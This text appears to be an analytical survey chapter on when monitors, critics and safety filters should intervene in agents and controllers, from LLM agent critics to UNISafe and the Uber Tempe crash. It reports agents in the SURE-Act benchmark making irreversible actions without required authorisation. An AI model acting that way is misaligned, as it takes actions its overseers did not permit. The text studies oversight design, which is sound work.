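For the action-based gate, Xue and colleagues prove a lower and an upper limit, and use the upper one to argue that a weak teacher holds the student back. However, the allowed gap has (1 − γ)² in its denominator, so with the same numbers it is about 11,300 times a term that depends on the teacher's randomness and the threshold. The upper limit is therefore higher than any possible total unless that term is below about 0.009.

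The experiments give better evidence that weak teachers hold students back. The team trained students in a driving simulator with strong, medium and weak teachers, then tested them on 50 new road scenes. Students trained with the value-based gate reached similar rewards regardless of the teacher's skill, and they surpassed the weaker teachers. Those trained with an action-based gate did much worse when the teacher was medium or weak. They also crashed or left their lane more often during training. The action-based gate did best on a simple pendulum task but performed poorly on two simulated walking robots.

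The version that Xue and colleagues tested estimates values with an ensemble of networks, and it also gives the teacher control when the networks disagree. Uncertainty therefore triggers intervention, whereas in most of the earlier examples it prevents it. Relying on the teacher in unfamiliar situations makes sense only if the teacher is safer there than an inexperienced student. The method also needs a reward signal to estimate values, and many real tasks don't have one.

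### Correcting a language model's failed attempts

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Time Intervention*, use advice to train language-model agents on tasks the agents almost never solve. They start from GRPO, a common training method in which a model attempts each task several times and learns from the differences in reward between attempts. If every attempt fails, there are no differences to learn from.

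The method intervenes only in that case. One copy of the model, which can see the grading criteria, looks for the step that made an attempt fail. A second copy rewrites that step in the model's own style. A third rejects the rewrite if it reveals the hidden criteria or could not follow from what the agent had seen.

The rewrite must also pass a gate based on *perplexity*, which measures how poorly the model being trained predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model gave each token (a word or part of a word) a typical probability of one in five. The gate accepts a rewrite if its perplexity is at most δ, so a larger δ makes the gate less strict. Perplexity measures how far the advice is from the learner's own behaviour, while the third copy of the model checks whether the advice is sound.

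Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a navigation benchmark with δ set to 0, 3, 5, 20 and no limit. At 0, the gate rejected everything and success barely improved. Results were better at 3 and best at 5. Training became unstable at 20. With no limit, performance improved steadily but levelled off clearly below the results at 5. The sweep covers only one model and one benchmark, so the best value may differ for others.

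They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on a single attempt and on all four attempts, for navigation and for a customer-support benchmark about telephone problems.

| Version | Navigation, one attempt | Navigation, all four | Support, one attempt | Support, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no corrections | 35 | 25 | 37 | 11 |
| No check for leaks and errors | 26 | 7 | 39 | 15 |
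| No perplexity gate | 50 | 24 | 54 | 18 |
| No token weighting | 55 | 33 | 61 | 20 |
| Full method | 57 | 39 | 61 | 32 |

On single attempts at navigation, accepting every checked correction gave about two thirds of the gain over GRPO, and the perplexity gate added the rest. But without the gate, the share of tasks solved on all four attempts did not improve. The check for leaks and errors mattered more than the gate, because training with unchecked corrections left the model worse at navigation than training without corrections.

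The token weighting in the table is a form of partial weight, applied after the gate has accepted a correction. Training gives more weight, up to a fixed limit, to tokens that became much more likely after the model saw the feedback on its mistake, so the model learns more from some parts of a correction than others. The weighting made little difference to single attempts but made success more repeatable.

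In another test, Chen and colleagues used a 397-billion-parameter model to correct a 9-billion-parameter one. The smaller model improved, but less than when it corrected itself, so the most capable adviser may not be the most useful one in training. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's corrections being further from what the smaller one would have written.

### When partial weight beats a gate

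The drone example shows how good a gate must be to beat partial weight. Suppose the steady push differs from day to day, with an average of zero and an average square of 1. On half the days the forecast is exactly right, and on the other half it is a random number with the same spread, unrelated to the wind. The table gives the average cost per step above that of the best possible controller.

| Strategy | Accurate days | Random days | All days |
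|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the forecast | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Full weight | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Half weight | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Gate that always recognises the type of day | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A perfect gate does best. If the gate's trust score identifies each type of day with probability p, the gate's average extra cost is 6 − 4p, so it beats giving every forecast half weight only when p is above 75%.

Setting the weight from the trust score works better still. In this example, the best λ equals the probability that the day's forecast is accurate. If the score is right 75% of the time, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 reduce the extra cost to 2.75, while the gate and the constant half weight both give 3. This requires a calibrated score. If the score stays high on unfamiliar inputs, the weight will be too high. A gate that completely blocks implausible forecasts is still useful, because any weight above zero lets part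 of a very large error through.

Partial weight works here because the penalty grows with the square of the error, so halving an error removes three quarters of its penalty. If the gain or loss from guidance were proportional to λ, the best weight would always be 0 or 1. A gate is clearly better when the compromise is worse than either option. For example, a car can pass an obstacle on the left or right, but averaging the two steering commands may send it into the obstacle.

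Some guidance, such as the typed instructions for the robot arm, cannot be averaged. The arm could follow the instructions on a random half of its tasks, but its expected success rate would then be halfway between the rates with and without them, so it would never exceed the better of the two.

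## Correcting an agent in the middle of a task

Corrections to a language-model agent are usually text, so a system can only give them or withhold them. They also arrive partway through a plan, so an agent about to give the right answer may read a warning, drop the answer and begin a search it never finishes. Even an accurate alarm therefore helps only if the agent can act on the correction and false alarms don't ruin too many good runs.

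### Recovery and disruption

Vasudev and colleagues, whose critic estimates the chance that an agent will fail, run every task twice, once with the agent alone and once with the critic intervening. Three rates describe the result:

- the failure rate p is the share of tasks that the agent fails alone
- the recovery rate r is the share of those failures that become successes with intervention
- the disruption rate d is the share of the agent's own successes that become failures with intervention

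Out of all tasks, a share pr changes from failure to success and a share (1 − p)d changes from success to failure. The success rate therefore changes by

pr − (1 − p)d.

This is positive when pr > d − pd. Adding pd to both sides gives p(r + d) > d, so intervention helps only if

p > d/(r + d).

The condition has the same form as the break-even rule for a single decision, but its terms describe whole runs, including everything the agent does after the correction.

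The team tried this on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, with an agent built on the small model Qwen-3-8B. The agent failed about 89% of the time. Intervention had a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%, so the threshold was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. The agent's failure rate was above this threshold, so the condition predicts a gain from intervention.

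The percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three for each task, in which intervention rescued 16 of 134 failures and ruined 9 of 16 successes, for a net gain of 7 runs, or 4.7 percentage points. Intervention helped overall, even though it ruined more than half of the successes, because failures far outnumbered successes.

The disruption rate was almost five times the recovery rate, yet recoveries outnumbered disruptions by 16 to 9. On the pilot tasks, checking the condition is the same as checking which count is larger. The rates are useful for predicting the effect of intervention at a different failure rate. If the agent failed only 70% of the time and the other two rates stayed the same, intervention would lower its success rate by 8.4 percentage points.

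The same condition applies to flagged runs alone if p is the share of alarms that are correct and the rescue and ruin rates are also measured on flagged runs. Suppose 90 of a critic's 100 alarms are correct. If correction rescues 5% of the 90 failing runs and ruins half of the 10 good ones, it rescues 4.5 runs and ruins 5. For correction to help on balance at these rates, more than about 91% of alarms (0.5/0.55) would have to be correct.

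### An accurate critic that lowered success

In their main experiment, Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic with 0.6 billion parameters on 7,636 steps from agents' runs. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing case gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. The critic reached 0.94 on tasks outside its training data, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

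The team then let the critic intervene in the work of three agents on three benchmarks. HotPotQA consists of questions that require several facts, and GAIA of problems that require web searches and other tools. The critic's training data did not cover the third benchmark, ALFWorld. The team tested four versions of the intervention, which either undid the last action or added a warning, and used either calibrated or raw scores. The critic could intervene up to three times per task.

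| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with intervention, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
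| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No version beat the agent alone on HotPotQA or GAIA. For MiniMax on GAIA, even the best version lost 30 points. The smaller losses on GAIA are less certain, because 30 tasks with three runs each are too few to reliably detect differences below about 12 points.

The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld with warnings based on raw scores. Its p-value was 0.014, but this version was the best of four. If that p-value is uncorrected, correcting for the four comparisons raises it to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate. They write that no intervention did harm on ALFWorld, but three of the 12 results in their table are below the agent's success rate without intervention, by up to 1.3 points.

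Intervention did not always help agents that failed often. Qwen failed 81% of GAIA tasks, and intervention still made it worse. The paper's pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA don't explain this, because Qwen's 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions would be an improvement. For MiniMax, the text gives 7.3 disruptions per recovery, but the two counts are nearly equal, at 62 and 61. The measured success rates are better evidence than the counts or the reported ratio.

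Changing the critic's threshold did not solve the problem. The team tried six values for Qwen on HotPotQA, using the version that undoes actions with calibrated scores.

| Threshold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 43% | 51% | 54% | 52% | 48% | 57% |

A high enough threshold would restore the 57% by preventing every intervention, but at 0.9, acting on the critic's most confident alarms still did harm. The differences between neighbouring thresholds may be noise, since the same version at 0.6 scored 54.7% in the main comparison and 51% here.

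Intervening at random times, as often as the critic did, gave a 49% success rate, so the critic's ability to recognise failure added only about two percentage points. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written for the situation raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below 57%, but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

The team also estimated the effect of a perfect critic by counting interventions only on runs that the agent would have failed. Success on HotPotQA would have risen by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. With no disruptions, the gain is pr, the failure rate times the recovery rate, so the recovery rates were about 18%, 16% and 11%. Even with perfect prediction, over 80% of failures would have remained, because these agents seldom turned a correction into a success.

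### Interventions in the first steps

All the losses that Vasudev and colleagues traced on HotPotQA and GAIA began in the first two steps, on questions that the agent answered correctly almost at once when working alone. In one example, the question was which star of the series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer immediately, but the critic intervened, so the agent ran a search, which triggered another intervention. The agent used up all its steps without answering. On HotPotQA, interventions raised the share of MiniMax's runs that ended without an answer from 3.3% to 46.1%.

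The team recommends blocking interventions in the first two steps, which recovered two to three points. But on ALFWorld, where tasks take longer, allowing only late interventions removed the benefit. Qwen succeeded in 4.3% of tasks when the system undid actions and 5.8% when it gave warnings, no better than the 5.8% it achieved alone. The small gain on ALFWorld therefore seems to have come from early interventions. A timing rule has to suit the task, because an early correction may interrupt a finished answer or prevent a long detour.

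Calibration had a similar effect, reducing interventions on GLM from 2.50 to 0.73 per task by lowering the critic's overconfident scores. On ALFWorld, however, raw scores did better than calibrated ones in five of six comparisons, by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Vasudev and colleagues explain that they fitted the calibration on question-answering tasks, so it suppressed useful interventions in the household tasks. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because they say elsewhere that they fitted it on ALFWorld data, and all these differences are too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

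### A test before deployment

Since r and d vary so much between agents, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them on 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. Engineers run each task with and without intervention, calculate d/(r + d), and switch intervention on only if the failure rate exceeds that value by a safety margin.

A pilot of this size can reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but not a small gain or loss. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, intervention rescued 7 of Qwen's failures and ruined 11 of its successes. The net loss of 4 tasks has a standard error of about 4, so a second set could easily show a gain. The ALFWorld pilot predicted the right direction but not the size. On the full set of 202 tasks, undoing actions added 2.1 points with raw scores and 1.1 with calibrated ones. (The text repeats the pilot's 4.7 for the full set, which contradicts the table.)

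Chance also affects the rates, because an agent may fail a task on one run and succeed on the next with no intervention. Always picking the better of two finished runs would raise Qwen's success on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%. If both runs come from the unmodified agent, about 11% of tasks fail the first time and succeed the second, and as many do the reverse. In a pilot, these changes can look like recoveries and disruptions. They cancel out in the net change on average, but they distort r, d and the threshold. Running the unmodified agent twice shows the size of this effect.

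The 68% figure also suggests letting an agent finish the task twice and choosing one result, instead of correcting it midway. Vasudev and colleagues recommend this when disruption rates are high. It requires a reliable way to choose, and their critic was unreliable. When one run succeeded and the other failed, the critic picked the successful run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

### Handing control back

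A controller can also do harm by staying in charge for too long. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, present SURE-Act, which decides what kind of step a tool-using agent should take next before the agent works out the details. The agent can ask the user a question, look something up, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one.

To train the controller, the team copied the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points. They forced one kind of step for one turn in each copy, then let the unmodified agent finish the task. They trained a small language model on the 3,115 results to predict success, interaction cost and critical errors, meaning irreversible actions without the required authorisation. The controller subtracts the predicted interaction cost and critical errors from the predicted success, and picks the step with the highest result.

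This training measures the effect of one intervention on an agent that then continues alone. In use, the controller can intervene again on the next turn, so the agent may never continue alone. When the controller stayed in charge for the whole task, it overrode 93% of the agent's decisions and lowered the benchmark score by 0.0707. The score gives credit for milestones reached and drops to zero after a critical error.

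Liu and colleagues added a rule that stops the controller when it proposes the same kind of step three times in a row. The system ignores the third proposal and returns control to the agent for the rest of the task. With this rule, the share of decisions the controller overrode fell to 23%, and the score rose to 0.0344 above that of the agent alone. For comparison, the scores of two runs of the unmodified agent differed by 0.0068.

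A separate set of runs varied the number of identical proposals needed to trigger the handover. The familiar tasks come from the 82 families used in development, and the unseen tasks from 89 others.

| Identical proposals before handover | Familiar: decisions overridden | Familiar: change in score | Unseen: decisions overridden | Unseen: change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | +0.0376 | 10% | +0.0355 |
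| 3 | 19% | +0.0358 | 20% | +0.0225 |
| 4 | 31% | +0.0353 | 32% | +0.0044 |
| 5 | 44% | +0.0119 | 42% | −0.0072 |

With a limit of one, the controller would hand over before doing anything, so the change would be zero. Any limit from two to four gave about the same gain on familiar tasks, but on unseen tasks the gain shrank with each increase and was gone at five. An engineer who tuned the limit only on familiar tasks could choose four and lose most of the gain on unseen ones.

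Even the gains at the planned limit of three are uncertain. On unseen tasks, the average gains were 0.0575, 0.0216 and 0.0252 for the three agents tested, which had 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. But when Liu and colleagues resampled whole task families to allow for the similarity of tasks within each family, the intervals for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter agents included zero, as did the interval for familiar tasks.

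The learned predictions may not be responsible for the gains. SURE-Act was compared with a fixed schedule that intervened about as often but always used the same kind of step. It scored 0.0197 higher than the schedule in one experiment and 0.0136 higher in a repeat, but the intervals for both differences included zero. On unseen task families, the controller was no better than chance at identifying the best step. Its gains there may come mostly from intervening briefly and then handing over, rather than from choosing the right step for each situation.

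With the stopping rule, scores rose, but so did the share of tasks with a critical error, by 2.2 percentage points on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, that share rose by 0.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter agent and 1.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter agent. The score already removes all credit for a task with a critical error, but real damage may be worse than a lost task. On familiar tasks, SURE-Act would do more harm than good if the additional damage from a critical error outweighed the value of about 1.6 fully completed tasks (0.0344/0.0220). Liu and colleagues therefore describe their result as being about competence, not safety.

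### When early confidence predicts little

Correcting an agent in the middle of a task also requires a signal that is already informative at that point. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on web-research and expert-level questions that can take dozens of steps. Five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, stated their confidence at every step. The confidence they stated at the end separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any score based on word probabilities exceeded an AUROC of 0.60, and at 90% of the way all were still below 0.70.

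The table shows what happens if a system raises an alarm whenever stated confidence is below a limit. On average, 62% of runs failed.

| Time of alarm | Confidence limit | Alarms that were right | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 68% | 62% |
| Halfway | 90% | 64% | 96% |
| At the end | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| At the end | 90% | 88% | 76% |

The 90% limit flags nearly every run at the halfway point, so its alarms are right about as often as a guess that every run will fail. By the condition for flagged runs, a correction then helps only if its disruption rate is less than 1.8 times its recovery rate. With the same limit at the end of a run, a correction can help with a disruption rate up to seven times its recovery rate.

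Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the question described a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent searched for ambassadors, then for Nobel laureates, then for both together, while its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. The combined search led it to the right man, and its final confidence was 95%. A system that intervened at 55% would have interrupted a search that was about to succeed.

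At least 87% of the runs on one benchmark included such a switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence was almost unrelated to success before the last switch, but moderately related five steps after it. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway.

Early confidence was more useful in TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Halfway through a task, three models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest that a command can change files and so limit what the agent can do later, whereas a web search changes nothing. They also found less path switching in these tasks.

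The team then compared two existing ways of using confidence in web research. One makes the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence drops below 80%. The other lets it finish, then restarts the task if its final confidence is below 90% and tells it that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models on all three benchmarks. The two methods differ in more than timing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of interrupting. Restarting also suits research because reading a web page has no side effects, whereas an agent that has already sent a payment cannot start again from the same state.

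### Warnings about specific pitfalls

Some corrections during a task do work well. The warning in the critic study told the agent only that its action might lead to failure. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives the agent more specific advice, and gives it before the action takes effect. The agent proposes an action, a second model predicts the result, and the agent can then keep or change its proposal.

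In a first study, the second model advised Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every step of science experiments in a text game, ScienceWorld, and of tasks on websites, WebArena-Lite. Most advice did not change the agent's action. The team sampled 400 pieces of advice that had changed the action and 400 that had not. In the first group, 77% warned of a pitfall, meaning that the action would fail or make no progress, compared with 29% in the second. When the agent received only the warnings, it did nearly as well as with all the advice and needed far fewer calls to the model. It did clearly worse when it received only the other advice, even though this meant more interventions.

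Wang and colleagues trained a model to advise an agent only when it predicted a pitfall. To create training examples, a language model compared failed and successful runs of the same task, marked where the failed run went wrong, and wrote a warning for that step. The researchers trained the advising model on these examples, then used reinforcement learning based on whether the agent succeeded after receiving its advice.

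| Version | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| Agent shown a similar solved task | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| Pitfall warnings, trained on examples | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Pitfall warnings, with reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 80.4% |

Mid-task correction can succeed even when the agent is already competent. On WebArena-Lite, the agent alone failed only 27% of the time, so correction could improve results only if the recovery rate was more than 2.7 times the disruption rate. In the ALFWorld pilot, by contrast, the disruption rate was almost five times the recovery rate. Good timing can't explain all of the improvement, however. On ScienceWorld, an agent that only saw a similar solved task did almost as well as one that received the first version of the warnings, so much of the benefit there comes from information about the environment.

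The team also varied how often the advising model spoke by changing the share of silent steps in its training examples. These results are from before reinforcement learning.

| ScienceWorld: steps with a warning | ScienceWorld: success | WebArena-Lite: steps with a warning | WebArena-Lite: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.0% | 69.9% | 39.2% | 72.3% |
| 32.8% | 70.0% | 31.0% | 75.0% |
| 26.4% | 72.3% | 24.1% | 72.5% |
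| 19.8% | 72.1% | 26.7% | 72.5% |
| 19.0% | 69.8% | 20.1% | 71.9% |
| 3.2% | 67.2% | 14.6% | 69.9% |

The model that warned least often had the lowest success rate on both benchmarks, so a gate can also be too strict. Still, warnings on 3.2% of ScienceWorld steps raised success from 54.6% to 67.2%, most of the gain that any version in the table achieved. On WebArena-Lite, four of the six versions did slightly worse than the unassisted agent, and the one that warned least often scored almost three points lower. Wang and colleagues chose the best version for each benchmark from these results, so the first version of the warnings may look better than it would on new tasks.

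### Advice that the recipient can follow up

The best next action also depends on who will carry on afterwards. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani et al., 2026) studies this in chess, where an assistant may replace a limited share of a player's moves. Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human, chooses moves assuming perfect play from then on, so its choice is not always the best one for a human player. Suppose its move forces a win, but only if the player follows it with ten exact moves. The player finds them 30% of the time and loses otherwise. A quieter move from which the same player wins 60% of the time would be the better replacement.

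The assistant therefore scores each possible move by

expected result if the player continues alone after the move − expected result if the player chooses the move too.

If an assistant may intervene only once in a game, the best move is the one with the highest score, and the best time to intervene is when that score peaks. During a live game, later scores aren't available yet, so the assistant has to choose when to intervene without them. To estimate the expected results, Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating move and how their games end.

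The first simulations covered single interventions in 100,000 positions at each of five ratings. Moves chosen to suit the player did better than Stockfish's at every rating. The advantage was over two percentage points for beginners rated 800 and about 0.3 points for players rated 2400, who make fewer mistakes afterwards.

When the assistant could intervene repeatedly, it did so whenever the predicted gain exceeded a threshold, so lowering the threshold raised the intervention rate. Moves chosen to suit the player worked better than Stockfish's up to an intervention rate of about 50% for players rated 800, but only up to 5% for those rated 2400. At high intervention rates, Stockfish's moves won more often at every rating. The assistant's score assumes the player continues alone, which becomes less true as the assistant makes more of the later moves. SURE-Act's training data rest on the same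 assumption, which may be one reason the controller did badly when it never handed back control.

Twenty people then played 600 games, each starting just after a move by Stockfish, the new method or the model of human play. For players rated below 2000, the new method led to significantly better results than either alternative. At the lowest ratings, it beat Stockfish's moves by more than 35 percentage points. Above 2000, it did no better than Stockfish, although the simulations had predicted a gap of at least 20 points at every level.

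These differences are far larger than an assistant would achieve in ordinary games, because Narayanan and colleagues used only positions where they expected the new method to win by at least 20 points. They did this because detecting the usual difference of one or two points could have taken tens of thousands of games. Each game also began with the chosen move already on the board, so the experiment doesn't show whether players would follow the advice if they had a choice.

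## When doing nothing is not safe

A closed gate protects people and equipment only if the base policy is acceptable. Some systems become less safe the longer they run without correction, and others rely on a person who may not be watching. In both cases, the designer has to weigh the risk of a wrong intervention against the risk of waiting.

### A default that gets worse

Suppose a two-wheeled robot leans slightly forward, and the lean grows by 20% at each step unless its motor pushes back:

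next lean = 1.2 × lean − correction.

Suppose a robot's lean grows by a fifth at each step if left uncorrected. A lean of 1 degree then doubles in about four steps and exceeds 6 degrees after ten. If the motor can remove at most 1 degree per step, a lean above 5 degrees grows faster than the motor can reduce it, and the robot will fall whatever the controller does.

If the controller acts when the lean is 1 degree, it needs two steps to bring the robot upright. If it waits eight steps, the lean is 4.3 degrees and recovery takes eleven steps. After nine steps, the controller can no longer bring the robot upright.

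Waiting also changes the break-even probability, h/(b + h). Suppose the harm h of a wrong correction stays at 3 units, while the benefit b of a right one starts at 1 unit and doubles every four steps. The break-even probability is then 3/4 at the start, 3/5 after four steps and 3/7 after eight, so a threshold fixed at 3/4 would soon be too strict. New readings may improve the trust score in the meantime, but they are useful only while a correction can still work.

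### Filters that step in before it is too late

A *safety filter* lets a person or another controller act freely until an action would lead to danger, then substitutes a safer one. The supervised controller is the base policy, and the substitute action is the guidance. When the gate stays closed, the filter doesn't replace the base policy's action, even if that action is dangerous.

The filter has to act well before the failure itself. If the leaning robot hits the floor at 10 degrees, a filter that waits until 6 degrees will watch it fall. Engineers find the true boundary, here 5 degrees, through *reachability analysis*, which gives each situation a value:

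value = the lower of (safety margin now, best value reachable at the next step).

At 6 degrees, the robot still has a margin of 4 degrees, but it will fall whatever it does, so the value is negative. The filter blocks any action that would lead to a situation with a negative value.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes such a filter for robots that rely on cameras. The filter gets its possible futures from a *world model*, a network that compresses images into a short description and predicts how each action will change it. These predictions can be badly wrong in situations that the training data did not cover. In one example, a simulated car had to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the data never showed it entering the rectangle. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into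 the rectangle, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car keep going.

Their method, UNISafe, therefore counts high uncertainty as a failure in its own right. Several networks predict the next description, and the filter calculates

uncertainty = spread of the pooled predictions − average spread of each network's own prediction,

where entropy measures the spread. If every network predicts that a block will slide somewhere between 0 and 2 centimetres, the two terms are equal and the uncertainty is zero. The outcome is random, but the networks agree about how random it is. If some predict that the block will stay put and others that it will fall, the pooled spread is larger and the uncertainty rises. The reachability analysis then steers the robot away from actions that would lead to such disagreement later.

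UNISafe intervenes on unfamiliar inputs because its guidance is the cautious option, just as the driving teacher takes over when its networks disagree. Raising UNISafe's uncertainty threshold therefore makes it less protective.

Seo and colleagues have no examples of truly unfamiliar situations, so they use a version of conformal calibration to set the threshold from familiar ones. They score each held-out run by a high percentile of its uncertainty values, then set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. With a 5% allowance at both stages, a new run in familiar conditions has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold on at least 95% of its steps. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many dangerous situations the filter will catch.

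One experiment tested how much the threshold matters, using a simulated car whose training data contained only safe drives. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly recognised 95% of unsafe situations and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe situations it recognised to 43%. Lowering it by the same amount did much less harm, as the filter still recognised 96% of unsafe situations and 85% of safe ones.

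In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The team compared filters across 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, ordinary randomness included in uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

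UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it replaced more than a third of the actions, and one attempt in five still failed. The most cautious version had two fewer failures per 100 attempts but also 18 fewer successes. If an unfinished attempt counts as zero, that tradeoff is worthwhile only when a failure is more than nine times as bad as a success is good.

The team also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, the block-stacking game. They replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower, and it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with a filter that considered only known failures.

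Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances. If someone changed the whole scene, every action might look uncertain, including the backup action, and the filter would have no safe action to switch to. They recommend a separate monitor for such cases. They also point out that the world model can be wrong about familiar situations, where a low uncertainty score would not reveal the error.

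### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this timeline.

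| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her |
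| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Recognised a bicycle in the car's path and an emergency, then began suppressing braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

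Uber's software defined an emergency as a hazard that it could avoid only by braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or by changing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this pause because false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently. The operator received no alert when the pause began.

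False alarms were a reasonable concern. In the previous 18 months, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Sudden braking makes such collisions more likely, although the count does not show how many it caused. But the pause applied only to hazards that required hard braking, when a one-second delay mattered most. At this speed, the car travelled almost 19 metres during the pause.

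The break-even rule shows how unsuitable the pause was when the car might hit a person. Suppose an unnecessary emergency stop does 1 unit of harm and a necessary one prevents 1,000. The car should then brake as soon as the chance of a real emergency exceeds about 0.1%.

After the pause, the software braked up to its limits only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The NTSB accepted that a short pause might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but found that failing to brake hard in an unavoidable crash increased the risk of testing on public roads.

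The limits on braking mattered as well as the pause. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, within these limits, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. If braking had built up four times as fast, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

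The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have avoided the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before the expected impact, avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber's software recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds later than that, so the way the Volvo system responded probably explains most of the difference in outcome. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, the same model of car either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

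Uber's design relied on the operator to intervene while the software took no action. She was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB identified her inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising operators poorly, and for doing too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works.

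According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then removed the pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash and let braking build up faster, at a rate of up to 20 m/s³. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber said that false alarms had not increased, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, where a car needs less distance to stop.

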